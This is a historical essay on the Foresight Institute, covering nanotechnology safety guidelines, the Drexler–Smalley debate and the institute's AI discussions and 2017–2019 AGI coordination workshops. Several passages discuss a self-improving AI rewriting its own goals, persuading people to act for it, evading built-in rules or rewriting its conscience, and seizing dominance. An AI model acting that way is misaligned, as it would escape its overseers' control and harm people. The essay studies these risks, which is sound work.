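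This was a problem for the guidelines because their technical rules worked best against accidents, which now looked easy to avoid. *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), the Foresight Institute's press release on the paper, still mentions the guidelines, but in it Peterson asked people to think less about runaway replicators and more about health, the environment and preventing aggression.

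The paper's reasoning about accidents is persuasive if nanofactories are the more efficient design, but nobody had built either kind of machine to test that. The claim about incentives is weaker. Lewis pointed out that controlled machines that feed on their surroundings could be useful for clearing rubble after a disaster or turning asteroids into habitats. He also cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that a defence against hostile replicators would itself need replicators. Engineers might therefore want foraging machines, which would bring back some of the accident risk.

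### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley doubted that any of these machines could work. He had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon, and was a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections to assemblers. To steer a chemical reaction, an assembler would need to control many atoms at once, and its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space because they would be made of atoms too. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off in the right place.

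Two years later the two men debated the matter in four letters. Baum (2003) introduced the letters to readers of a chemistry magazine in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler complained that Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. His own designs would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing has to hold them one by one. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, do precise chemistry without fingers to hold each atom.

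Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, so an assembler that relied on them could not make anything unstable in water. It could produce the materials of living things, he wrote, but not silicon crystals, steel or titanium. If Drexler had in mind something that worked like an enzyme without water, he was relying on a branch of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries, and Smalley asked him to describe it.

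Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on random motion in a liquid. Holding the molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions, and chemical groups fixed nearby could reproduce some of the effects of a solvent. He calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches.

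Smalley was not persuaded. He replied that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but seldom the one you want. He thought the reactions that would work reliably this way made up "a very, very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, which were never part of his proposal. Smalley's point about water isn't decisive either, since chemists already make diamond and semiconductors without it. But his last objection is fundamental, because a nanofactory needs a sizeable set of reliable reactions, and Drexler's evidence that they exist was mostly theoretical.

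Smalley and Drexler also argued about public fear. Smalley described reading 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He believed that such talk threatened public support for research. Drexler thought that false reassurance was more likely to cause a backlash, and that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming itself. The institute's warnings had led one of the best-known scientists in nanotechnology to publicly blame its founder for endangering the whole field.

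### A verdict of "too early to tell"

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress ordered something close to one in a 2003 law. The law called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", the process by which molecules settle into ordered structures without outside guidance. On the institute's website, a reader who posted as 2012Rocky passed on a complaint that this wording left out molecular manufacturing. The committee that carried out the study considered molecular manufacturing anyway.

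The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that self-assembly could certainly make materials and simple devices, but that errors accumulate as products become more complex. If each joint has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, for example, a product with a million joints comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million joints about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex products therefore need a way to correct errors, which simple self-assembly lacks.

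The committee also looked at more controlled methods. Researchers had used the tip of a scanning microscope to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and in 2004 a team in Australia used the technique to place single phosphorus atoms in silicon. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at this scale. It calculated that chip factories would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if the industry kept halving its smallest features every five years or so.

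The committee gave no verdict on Drexler's nanofactories. His arguments used accepted science but described devices that nobody yet had the tools to build. The committee compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket. It wrote that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

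Christine Peterson called this "quite good" by the standards of earlier reports from Washington, and hoped that federal money would follow. She had reason to be relieved, since a national committee had declined to call the idea impossible. But the uncertainty hurt the guidelines nearly as much as a refutation would have. A funding agency might well pay for an experiment to find out whether a machine can work, but it has much less reason to adopt detailed rules against that machine's escape while the answer is unknown.

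### The word changes its meaning

Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for work based on assemblers. By 2003 he was calling his goal "molecular manufacturing", because other people were using "nanotechnology" for almost anything very small. The US government defined nanotechnology partly by length scale for federal research. Jacobstein remarked that most of chemistry would qualify if the only criterion were a size below 100 nanometres.

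Under this definition, nanotechnology products already existed and had their own risks. Very small particles can enter the lungs, pass through the skin or cross the barrier that protects the brain. The industrial codes that Mantovani and colleagues reviewed deal with such hazards. Bayer's code, for instance, recommends handling nanomaterials as pastes or granules where possible, so that workers do not breathe them in. DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, developed a six-step procedure for assessing a material over its whole life.

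Version 6 of the guidelines included these concerns. Jacobstein treated them separately from the dangers of replicators and expected regulators to handle them by extending existing health and environmental rules. This brought the guidelines closer to what policy makers were discussing, but it didn't give anyone a new reason to adopt them. Chemical companies and health agencies knew far more about toxic particles than the institute did, and hardly anyone was asking for rules about replicators.

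The institute took up more practical work, which it describes in *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, a web page whose address is still named after the guidelines. In July 2005 it joined the American advisory group to an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) committee that was drawing up nanotechnology standards. One of the committee's working groups dealt with health, safety and the environment, but David Forrest, the institute's representative, worked first on measurement and then on terminology. He tried to keep Drexler's meaning of "nanosystems" in the official vocabulary and to restore the original sense of "top down" and "bottom up". He called the process "glacial", and after three years ISO still had no agreed definition of nanotechnology.

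In June 2005, the institute and Battelle, a research organisation that helps manage US national laboratories, started a larger project, a technology roadmap, with $250,000 from the Waitt Family Foundation. More than 70 scientists, theorists and business leaders worked on it, and three national laboratories hosted their meetings. The final version appeared in December 2007. Peterson (2008) announced its official launch the next month in *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available*.

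The roadmap sets out research paths from existing laboratory techniques to atomically precise manufacturing. Peterson's outline of its contents covers components, modelling, fabrication, applications and a research agenda, but lists no section on safety. The steering committee included senior figures from Oak Ridge and Brookhaven national laboratories and prominent chemists from Harvard, Berkeley and Northwestern. Sun Microsystems, where Joy had been chief scientist when he wrote his essay, was among the funders. Established scientists were evidently willing to help the institute plan the technology, but the guidelines had never attracted such support. This difference is probably the best single explanation of where the institute's effort went.

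### Nobody was waiting for the rules

Lewis defended the change of priorities in July 2009, in a talk to a workshop in the online world Second Life. He compared replicators with recombinant DNA, the precedent the Monterey drafters had chosen. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules for splicing genes. Lewis thought they succeeded because they kept to the question of which precautions would make their experiments safe enough, which was urgent and which science could answer. Researchers had suspended some of the work until they had an answer.

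Lewis expected replicators to be decades away, and none of the research needed in the next ten years or so was on hold until there were rules about their escape. He called accidental escape a "red herring" and said Drexler had recognised this by 1988. He argued that the real parallel with 1975 was the safety of nanomaterials already in commercial use. Among the longer-term problems, he worried more about government surveillance and about how people would earn a living if artificial general intelligence and molecular manufacturing did all the work.

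This convincingly explains why scientists ignored the guidelines, but it is harder to reconcile with the institute's original purpose. Drexler had hoped to have sound ideas ready before the breakthroughs came, while Lewis expected no serious discussion until most people agreed that the technology existed or was close. In the meantime, Lewis recommended publicising progress, lobbying for research and holding conferences on the technology's effects. Meetings on specific safety questions would follow once the technology looked credible. His plan put speeding up the technology ahead of most of the preparation for it. Joy would have objected that it is too late to control knowledge once it exists.

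### Fantasists or interested parties

Many scientists and officials thought the institute was worrying about a fantasy. Smalley said so in print, and a paper for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing reported that many experts considered Joy's similar fears better suited to science fiction. The New Atlantis (2004) replied that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he published his detailed analysis. That is a fair answer to anyone who calls molecular manufacturing impossible, but it doesn't show that the technology would work, as the National Research Council's committee made clear two years later.

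Lewis quotes a subtler complaint from the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, who wrote in 2006 that the guidelines treat self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely, yet nearly half of them deal with it. Jacobstein's text contains a reasonable reply, which is that manufacturers may have no use for autonomous replicators, but terrorists might. Rothblatt proposed a treaty that would give one international organisation the exclusive right to produce replicators.

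One could also make the opposite objection, that the institute was too close to the technology to write its rules. Merkle, for instance, spoke for the guidelines in 2000 while he worked for Zyvex. Lewis notes that critics later faulted the Asilomar scientists for regulating themselves without involving anyone else. The Monterey group included people from law and defence, but it met at the invitation of advocates.

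Reynolds offered the fullest defence of self-regulation. He argued that colleagues notice misconduct that an official would miss, and that people often follow professional norms where no law can reach them. He also cited a study commissioned by Greenpeace, which judged a moratorium impractical but warned that governments might impose one if the field failed to regulate itself. Jacobstein agreed that professional norms could work at least as well as law against unsafe practice, but he called them a first line of defence and accepted that the public would probably want some oversight by elected representatives.

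This answer works well against carelessness in laboratories, whose staff have reputations to protect and no wish to cause harm, but poorly against a government that wants new weapons. Since 2004, Drexler and Phoenix had worried most about that second danger.

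## What place did AI have at the institute before 2011?

AI was part of Drexler's case for preparing early, so it was a familiar subject at the institute long before the guidelines lost prominence. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines, and Drexler discussed them again, along with replicators, in his chapter on dangers.

### Machines that design machines

Drexler distinguished "social AI", which aimed at machines that could pass for a person in conversation, from "technical AI", which aimed at machines that could do science and engineering. Technical AI interested him more, because a program can do engineering without being able to converse. His main example of technical AI was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a science-fiction war game and won a national tournament in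 1981. He won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the rules.

Drexler expected AI and assemblers to speed each other up. Design software would help engineers develop the first assemblers, assemblers would build far better computers, and those computers would run better design software. He thought such machines might eventually think a million times faster than people, fast enough to do a year of design work in about 32 seconds. The speed-up applies only to thinking, so a week-long experiment would still take a week unless assemblers also shortened it.

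This feedback made preparation more urgent, because people might have very little time between the first crude assembler and a flood of advanced products. Drexler also wrote that thinking machines themselves, like replicators, threatened people and life on Earth, because machines were improving much faster than organisms evolve. He worried about governments too. Rulers have always needed people as workers and soldiers, but a state with capable machines and replicators might decide it could do without them, so even machines that obeyed their owners perfectly could help bring about a catastrophe.

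Drexler's remedy was to build trustworthy systems out of parts that sometimes fail. A bridge cable has many strands, so it holds when one breaks. But identical copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so Drexler recommended that separate teams write different versions and that the system use the majority answer. If three versions are each wrong once in a hundred times, and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong together only about once in 3,400 times. This method helps much less against capable programs that share an aim their owners dislike, because their errors are related.

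### Programs that trade

Two years after the book, Drexler was at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Mark Miller, who later helped draft the guidelines at Monterey, was at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. They published three papers on "agoric open systems", named after the *agora*, the Greek marketplace. The main one, *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), proposed that programs should buy and sell the resources of the computers they run on.

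An ordinary operating system works like a planned economy, with fixed rules for how much memory and processor time each program gets. Miller and Drexler thought this would fail on large networks, because the knowledge of which tasks matter most is scattered among thousands of programmers. In an agoric system, the owners of the machines charge programs for resources. Programs pass the cost on to whoever they serve, and may add a royalty for their authors. If one person owns everything, the money circulates within the system and the owner can see which activities are expensive.

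One of their examples is the "round-robin" scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn on the processor. Suppose ten programs run one process each, and one of them starts ten more. That program now has 11 of the 20 processes, so its share rises from 10% to 55%, while each of the others falls to 5%. A program that had to pay for its turns would gain nothing from this. *Markets and Computation* also outlines a companion paper's scheme for memory, in which programs pay rent and the system evicts any that nobody will pay to keep.

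A market also needs property rights. No program in an agoric system may read or alter the contents of another, and even the ability to send another program a message is a right that somebody must grant. Miller and Drexler called this capability security. Program A can reach program B in only three ways:

- A's creator already had access to B and gave it to A at the start.
- A program that already had access to B passed it on to A in a message.
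- A created B.

Suppose a user wants an unfamiliar program to translate a letter. On a typical personal computer of the time, the program could open anything its user could open, including the rest of the correspondence. In a capability system, the user would give it access only to the letter. The user would not need to know whether the program was trustworthy or well written, because a bad one would have very little to steal or damage. Checking what a program can access is usually easier than working out everything it might do, especially if the program is complicated or changes as it runs.

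The protection has to start at the bottom of the system. Miller and Drexler explained that running a safe language on top of an unsafe one does not secure the system, even though almost any general programming language can imitate any other. The safe language would protect its programs from one another, but a program in the unsafe layer below could ignore the rules and tamper with all of them. Because "security rests on inabilities", it cannot come from an added layer, which can give a system new abilities but cannot remove those it already has.

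Capability security has limits. The translator could still mistranslate the letter or persuade its user to hand over more files. Withholding access limits the damage a program can do, but somebody still has to decide sensibly what access to give it.

Miller and Drexler wanted to advance AI as well as make software safe. They argued that large agoric systems could help achieve artificial intelligence, and they expected molecular machines to lead to desktop computers more powerful than a billion mainframes of their day. The papers were their own work, not institute policy, but members were still discussing the ideas in 2000, when one of their meetings included a session on designing incentives for agoric systems.

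### Run-away AI on the programme

That meeting, "Confronting Singularity", was held in May 2000 and included Jacobstein's session on version 3.6 of the guidelines. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had popularised "the Singularity" as a name for a time when machines smarter than people would make the future impossible to predict. The institute disagreed that the future would be unpredictable. In its invitation to the meeting, *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), it told the 200 expected participants that they could still affect the outcome by influencing "initial conditions".

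The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists more than 60 topics for the weekend, including about six mainly on machine intelligence, compared with three sessions on intellectual property. AI was one recognised subject among many, and some of the notes for the AI sessions describe the danger bluntly.

Peter Voss, an AI developer, prepared the session on "run-away AI". He asked participants to assume that human-level AI was possible and likely within 5 to 30 years. Such a system could redesign itself better than people could, raising its own intelligence and rewriting its main goals. Voss found it hard to see how anyone could contain or outsmart it, since it could act directly or talk people into acting for it. He thought the best available approach was to ask what values a rational machine would develop, and how its surroundings and built-in motives would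 shape them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was scheduled to help lead the session on robotics. The session's notes connect AI to nanotechnology. They cite estimates that matching the human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nanotechnology would provide more than enough computing power even at the higher figure. It might also provide instruments for recording a living brain in enough detail to copy its methods into software.

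The same notes raise the question of whether an AI that improves itself would keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence or meet diminishing returns. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into two years, but if each takes twice as long, the first ten will take 1,023 years. Self-improvement alone is therefore not enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Voss's scenario needs the first pattern, or something close to it, and his notes give no evidence for it beyond the assumption that a machine would be better than people at the work.

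Another session was about whether anyone who debugs a human-level AI should first take the Hippocratic oath. The institute had tentatively scheduled Bill Joy to lead it.

### The founders of AI risk as guests

Two people who later did much to establish AI risk as a field spoke at the institute's gatherings in these years. The first, Eliezer Yudkowsky, "rushed out" a version of his paper *Coding a Transhuman AI* in time for the May 2000 meeting, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That July he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was for many years one of the few organisations devoted to the dangers of advanced AI.

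The programme for the next gathering, the Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000), introduces him as having a plan to make machine intelligence "happen sooner", because he thought people needed it right now. He was not yet known for warnings about AI. Jacobstein spoke the same day on preventing accidents and abuse with nanotechnology. At this meeting, at least, the talk of safety was about replicators rather than AI.

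Bostrom's contribution was closer to later AI safety. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, which he later founded at Oxford, he gave a talk titled *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* at the Foresight Institute's gathering on the weekend of 20–22 April 2001. Three weeks later he told a mailing list that the written version was ready. The abstract of that paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2001), names nanotechnology and machine intelligence together as sources of unprecedented opportunities and risks. Bostrom argued that ordinary risk management does not work for existential risks because it mostly depends on learning from accidents, and an existential catastrophe may leave nobody to learn. The paper became a founding text for the study of existential risk, and an audience at a nanotechnology organisation's event was among the first to hear it.

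People associated with the institute also took part in events on machine intelligence. Ralph Merkle joined a symposium on the subject in April 2000, according to a notice that Peterson circulated and Engelbart (2000) forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. Peterson spoke at the Singularity Summit of 2006, on a programme with Drexler, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Her abstract, which she posted in the Foresight Institute's *Reserve now for summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc., moi*, treats advanced nanotechnology and machine intelligence as a single problem of steering the future so that it works "for both humans and the biosphere".

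These meetings show that the institute's members knew the arguments about AI early, from the people making them. They are weaker evidence about the institute's priorities, because discussing a topic at a gathering with 60 of them did not commit anyone to it. The institute wrote guidelines for replicators but not for AI.

### A conscience for machines

J. Storrs "Josh" Hall did the most sustained work on AI in the institute's circle. He was a Senior Associate, the institute's term for a pledged member, and later worked for the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. He brought a draft on machine ethics to the May 2000 meeting. The institute announced the final version under the title *"Ethics for Machines" paper*, with a strong recommendation from Drexler, who had also commented on a draft.

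Hall (2000) argued in *Ethics for Machines* that the familiar safeguard from Isaac Asimov's stories, a built-in law against harming people that every robot must obey, would fail with machines smarter than their makers, because they would find the loopholes or rewrite the rules. In his notes for the meeting, he pointed out that corporations already hire the best minds available to get around tax law. The machines would first get rid of any rule that obviously favours humans.

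Hall wanted to give machines a conscience instead, and he began with a theory of how humans got theirs. He compared morality to language. Children are born with a capacity to learn a grammar, and which one they learn depends on where they grow up. Similarly, he argued, people inherit a capacity to learn and obey a moral code, and the codes vary and evolve. A code spreads when it makes people act against their immediate interests in ways that help their society prosper. For example, two neighbours may each gain by cheating the other, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if neither had. People who feel that cheating is simply wrong avoid this outcome without having to calculate.

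Intelligent machines would face the same kind of trap with one another, so Hall expected those with consciences to do better in the long run. He did not want to wait for evolution to produce them, since many societies of quarrelsome machines might rise and fall first. He urged people to understand their own moral sense well enough to build something like it, and warned that building "superhuman sociopaths" would be blatantly stupid. He also went further than most people who worry about AI, writing that if people could make machines morally better than themselves, they would have a duty to do so.

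Hall was right that a list of prohibitions is a weak defence against a cleverer opponent. His alternative depends on the machine wanting to keep its conscience, and his own paper gives a reason to doubt that it would. He observed that when people start to tinker with their moral codes, they first adjust them to suit their own interests. A machine that can rewrite its rules can presumably rewrite its conscience too.

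Machines that deal fairly with one another might also not deal fairly with people. Cooperation benefits parties who can help or hurt each other, and Hall expected humans to become the "lower-order creatures". He answered that a sound ethics would have to be universal, and as valuable to the machines as to us, but his evolutionary theory explains cooperation within a society better than kindness towards the weak. He acknowledged that there had been virtually no research on machine ethics.

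The institute had asked its readers whether the paper should grow into a book, and Hall later wrote one, *Beyond AI*. One of its chapters, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, addresses the "hard takeoff", in which a psychopathic AI suddenly appears at a superhuman level and achieves universal dominance. Hall predicted that AIs would instead become wiser and more honest than people. The institute's leading writer on AI was therefore an optimist, but he thought the good outcome would take deliberate work.

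### Foresight 2010

In January 2010 the institute gave AI as much prominence as nanotechnology at a major conference for the first time. The conference marked 20 years since the 1989 Palo Alto conference, and its subject was the "synergy" of molecular manufacturing and AGI.

The Foresight Institute's announcement, *Foresight 2010*, argues for joining nanotechnology and AI. It says the original vision of nanotechnology had two parts: working at the scale of atoms, which researchers had taken up with enthusiasm, and "autogenous" systems, which can make more of themselves and which most researchers had neglected. The institute planned to cover such systems "from nanofactories to self-improving AIs".

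Autogeny is broader than replication. It includes the nanofactory that Drexler and Phoenix described in 2004, and machine shops that make parts for their own machines. The announcement also calls science autogenous, since ideas lead to more ideas, and applies the term to any mind that learns. Hall probably contributed the word, as he kept his papers on a website named after it.

How such a system behaves depends on how fast it grows and on what the announcement calls feedstock closure, meaning how much of what the system needs it can supply for itself. A machine shop that makes all its parts except electric motors can expand only as fast as somebody delivers motors. The artificial "vitamin" in version 3.7 of the guidelines was a deliberate gap of this kind. Closure matters both to an engineer who wants fast growth and to one who wants to prevent runaway growth, and the announcement mentions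 grey goo and economic displacement as questions that depend on these details.

The grouping has a weakness because self-improvement differs from copying. People can count a nanofactory's copies of itself and ration their supplies, but an AI that improves itself produces a different system, whose abilities nobody has yet measured. The AI's growth might follow either pattern in the calculation above, and the theory of copying machines does not predict which.

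The institute illustrated the possible effect with two growth rates. Since the Industrial Revolution, it said, economies had grown by up to 7% a year, while computing capability had grown by up to 70%. A quantity that grows at a yearly rate *r* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *r*) years:

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 10.2 years | 2 times | 3.9 times |
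| 70% | 1.3 years | 202 times | about 40,600 times |

If manufacturing and intellectual work began to grow like computing, the institute concluded, the effect on society would be profound.

The conclusion follows, but it rests on a demanding assumption. The 7% describes the output of a whole economy, while the 70% describes a single technology at its best. In his 2000 paper, Hall had put the long-run improvement in computing power for the same price at 50% a year, which gives a factor of 58 in ten years instead of 202. Computing had also improved this quickly for decades without the rest of the economy keeping up, because most goods and services still needed land, materials and human labour. The conference's premise was that molecular manufacturing and AGI together might loosen those limits, but neither existed, and each would have to work very well.

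The economist Robin Hanson thought growth could be even faster. According to SKMurphy's *Foresight 2010 Conference Day Two* (2010), an attendee's account, he repeated the argument of his article "Economics of the Singularity". Hanson pointed to two large jumps in the growth rate, one with farming and one with industry. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time of the world economy from about 15 years to weeks or months. He thought the most likely cause would be machines able to replace human workers. Two past jumps are a very small sample for predicting a third, though they show that growth rates can change drastically.

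The attendee complained that neither Hanson, in his talk, nor the economist David Friedman seemed to address what molecular manufacturing and AI might produce. When Hanson posted the talk on his blog, Overcoming Bias (2010), a reader objected that he underestimated nanotechnology, which the reader said would transform construction, transport, food and health care as well as manufacturing.

The conference treated AI mainly as an opportunity. The announcement mentions dangers in general terms, but says that a better understanding of autogeny in software should lead to more robust systems and ultimately to "true artificial intelligence", which it presents as a good outcome. The conference page of the Foresight Institute (2010) names six talks, including "Uplifting One Billion People in Ten Years" and "A New Direction in AI Research". Only one title, "Don't Fear the Singularity, but Be Careful: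 Friendly AI Design", contains a warning, and it is a mild one. The speaker came from the Singularity Institute.

This division of labour was still in place that December, when the investor Peter Thiel's foundation invited a group of unusual nonprofits to pitch to about 200 possible donors. A news report quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* lists the Singularity Institute among the other groups and gives the Foresight Institute's goal as "harnessing nanotechnology". The Foresight Institute did not begin its own workshops on AGI until 2017.

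## How did the institute begin to convene people on AI safety?

The institute held its first workshop on AGI in San Francisco on 10 August 2017. Foresight was very small at the time. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, a summary of the institute's tax filings, gives its income as $173,114 in 2015 and $454,996 in 2017, when every officer earned less than $50,000.

Julia Bossmann succeeded Paul Melnyk as president of the institute in 2016, and the filings still list her in 2018. By December 2018, Steve Burgess was president, according to the Foresight Institute's *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* (2018), a fundraising letter that Allison Duettmann signed as "next President". The filing for 2020 lists both Burgess and Duettmann as president, so she presumably took over that year. She led the institute until October 2026 and is still on its board.

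Duettmann had the closest connection to the new subject. She joined in 2015 and has a master's degree from the London School of Economics, where she focused on the philosophy of AI, according to her Foresight Institute profile page, *Allison Duettmann*. She wrote the report on the 2017 workshop and was the lead author of the next two. Bossmann was president when the AGI workshops began, but she is not on any of the three lists of participants, so Duettmann probably had more to do with the workshops.

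### How soon, and how many developers?

The 22 people at the first workshop included researchers from OpenAI, Google Brain, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and existential risk research centres at Oxford and Cambridge. Duettmann (2017) explained in her report, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner. The institute wanted to discuss how governments and developers should respond.

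The participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 0 to 80 years. Those who said 0 thought that civilisation as a whole was already a superintelligence, or that some primitive AGI already existed. Many saw a substantial chance of AGI within 25 years, and the group took seriously the possibility that it would arrive in 5 to 10. Few trusted these estimates, because much depended on what kind of problem AGI is. It might resemble quantum gravity, where one missing insight could come at any time, or building a cell from scratch, which biologists understand well enough to know that it will take many decades. Researchers increasingly compared it to building a quantum computer, a hard task that might be achieved by steadily improving existing methods.

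They disagreed about whether to hurry to build AGI. One argument for hurrying was that computers keep improving, so an AGI built later would run on more powerful hardware and might improve itself to superintelligence within days or hours, before people could intervene. Another was that humanity is in danger for as long as anyone might build and misuse an AGI. A limited system, deployed early, might end that period by preventing a hostile takeover.

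Duettmann described this as a trade-off between "state risk", which people run for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, and "transition risk", which they run once, when they leave it. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of waiting carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and deploying the limited system carries a one-time 10% chance. The total risk is then 9.6% for a ten-year wait and about 18% for a twenty-year wait. Early deployment is safer only if the dangerous period would otherwise last more than about ten and a half years. The comparison assumes that the 10% stays fixed, but safety research during the wait might reduce it.

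Drexler had recently suggested a way to delay AGI without giving up its benefits. Developers could automate AI research task by task and offer the results as separate services, so that nobody would need a single all-purpose agent until people knew how to make one safe. But the developers closest to AGI would decide whether to do this, and they might see a collection of narrow systems as permanently inferior.

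The participants also disagreed about the multipolar scenario, a future with many powerful AI systems and owners, none of which dominates the rest. Supporters cited totalitarian states as evidence of the dangers of concentrated power. Critics replied that rivals would take turns holding a brief technical lead, and that each would be tempted to attack while ahead. A single developer far ahead of the others could slow down and work on safety without losing its lead, but its rivals might threaten it with nuclear weapons to stop it from winning. The meeting reached no consensus.

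It did discuss five ways for competing developers to cooperate:

| Proposal | How it might prevent a race | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade in data | Developers who need one another's data have a reason to stay on good terms | The free data on the internet may be enough to build AGI |
| Permitted levels of AI | Regulators sort systems into green, yellow and red, and bar self-improving systems and advanced hardware | Software is much harder to monitor than hardware |
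| A global council | All affected parties negotiate in one place | Members can ignore its decisions |
| Smart contracts | A program automatically punishes any party that breaks an agreement, for instance by releasing its national secrets | Hackers or programming errors could set off the punishment |
| A common project | Developers treat safe AI as a shared good, on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Each can still gain by cheating and moving first |

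The smart contract is the most inventive of these, but it depends on monitoring the software, which the participants had already identified as a problem. If a developer would gain 10 units by cheating and the contract would impose a penalty of 30, the contract deters cheating only when the chance of detection is above one in three. A larger penalty would make up for poor monitoring, but it would also make a false alarm more destructive. Duettmann compared the risks to those of the "doomsday device" that strategists discussed during the Cold War.

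### Why an AI race might be harder to stop

In a survey, 72% of respondents chose coordination, especially between the great powers, as the subject for 2018. More than 50 people took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. In their report, also called *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) compared a race for AGI with the nuclear arms race and the space race, and thought it might be harder to manage than either.

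Hardly anyone wants a nuclear war for its own sake, but AGI could bring enormous profits. Only governments could afford to build nuclear weapons and early rockets, whereas AI was getting cheaper and researchers shared many of their models. Satellites can also find missile sites and large nuclear plants, but dangerous AI research may look the same as harmless AI research.

The argument about cost is the weakest. The report also noted that university laboratories could not match the computing power of the top companies, and it cited a 2017 survey that found only 45 projects trying to build AGI. If the most capable systems need vast amounts of computing, there will be fewer developers to watch, and they will be easier to find.

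The authors also warned that a race could cause a war before anyone built AGI. Rivals would have more reason to stop a country the closer it seemed to success, and that country would struggle to prove that its system was safe or that it meant to share the benefits.

They recommended that countries first cooperate on concrete, lower-stakes issues to build trust and working arrangements for later. They doubted that Western governments would lead the effort and put more hope in individuals. Respected researchers could refuse to work for reckless companies, and American and Chinese experts could talk privately, away from the press. They admitted that such social pressure might be too weak when so much was at stake.

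They praised OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Making the promise in public lets outsiders hold the company to account but gives them no way to enforce it.

Openness about research was less clearly helpful. Stuart Armstrong, one of the report's authors, had worked on a model of AI races in which a team that knows it is far ahead can take more care over safety. If the teams are roughly level, knowing one another's progress in detail tempts each of them to take a little less. The authors still expected the trust that comes from sharing information to matter more in practice.

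### Cooperation as a plan

The third workshop, on 20 June 2019, was about practical steps. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues (2019) summarised its sessions in another report titled *Artificial General Intelligence*. Brian Tse, of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, proposed an initiative to connect Chinese and foreign developers. He thought they could work together on accidents, misuse, racing and the sharing of benefits, even while their governments were at odds.

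Jeffrey Ladish led a session on nuclear war. Better AI could make missile-warning systems more reliable and prevent false alarms, but faster autonomous weapons would leave leaders less time to think. A country that merely appeared close to AGI might also provoke a first strike.

Pindar Wong, of the Hong Kong Smart Contracts Initiative, suggested "Proof-of-Training" tokens, which developers would earn by keeping verifiable records of how they trained their systems. If one developer's tokens suddenly jumped, the others would see that it was pulling ahead. The scheme could reassure developers who want to be open, but a secret project would not claim any tokens.

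Peter Eckersley's session discussed OpenAI's decision earlier that year to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model, for fear of spam and fake news. Participants saw many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as delaying a release or limiting it to certain groups. They also suggested that authors describe the possible harms of their research, and that a panel of experts help identify them.

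By the time of the workshop, the institute's own representatives had moved far towards one side of the 2017 argument. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann presented a draft book, later published as *Gaming the Future*, that favoured a lasting multipolar world. They argued that civilisation already works as a superintelligence that serves people, because most of its dealings are voluntary, and that AI systems could join it on the same terms. This would avoid the hard problem of giving a machine human values.

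Robin Hanson's session gave reasons to doubt that it would. People might lose influence as AI systems multiplied, and competition over several generations could remove much of what humans value, perhaps even consciousness. Like the cooperation in Hall's machine ethics, voluntary exchange protects people only while they have something to offer.

### A rule for choosing subjects

The institute held its next such workshop three years later, on cryptography and computer security. Duettmann (2023) explained the change in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session on 20 March 2023. She wrote that the institute weighs how much attention an important issue already receives against how much its own community can contribute. It had held workshops on coordination when AI races first became a concern. Then "a lot of governance work popped up", so it turned to connecting computer security experts with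 AI safety researchers, which she thought few others were doing.

She applied the same rule to the institute's other work. Most of its fellowships, prizes, workshops and seminars were still in molecular nanotechnology, because the field remained undervalued and the institute's members knew it unusually well.

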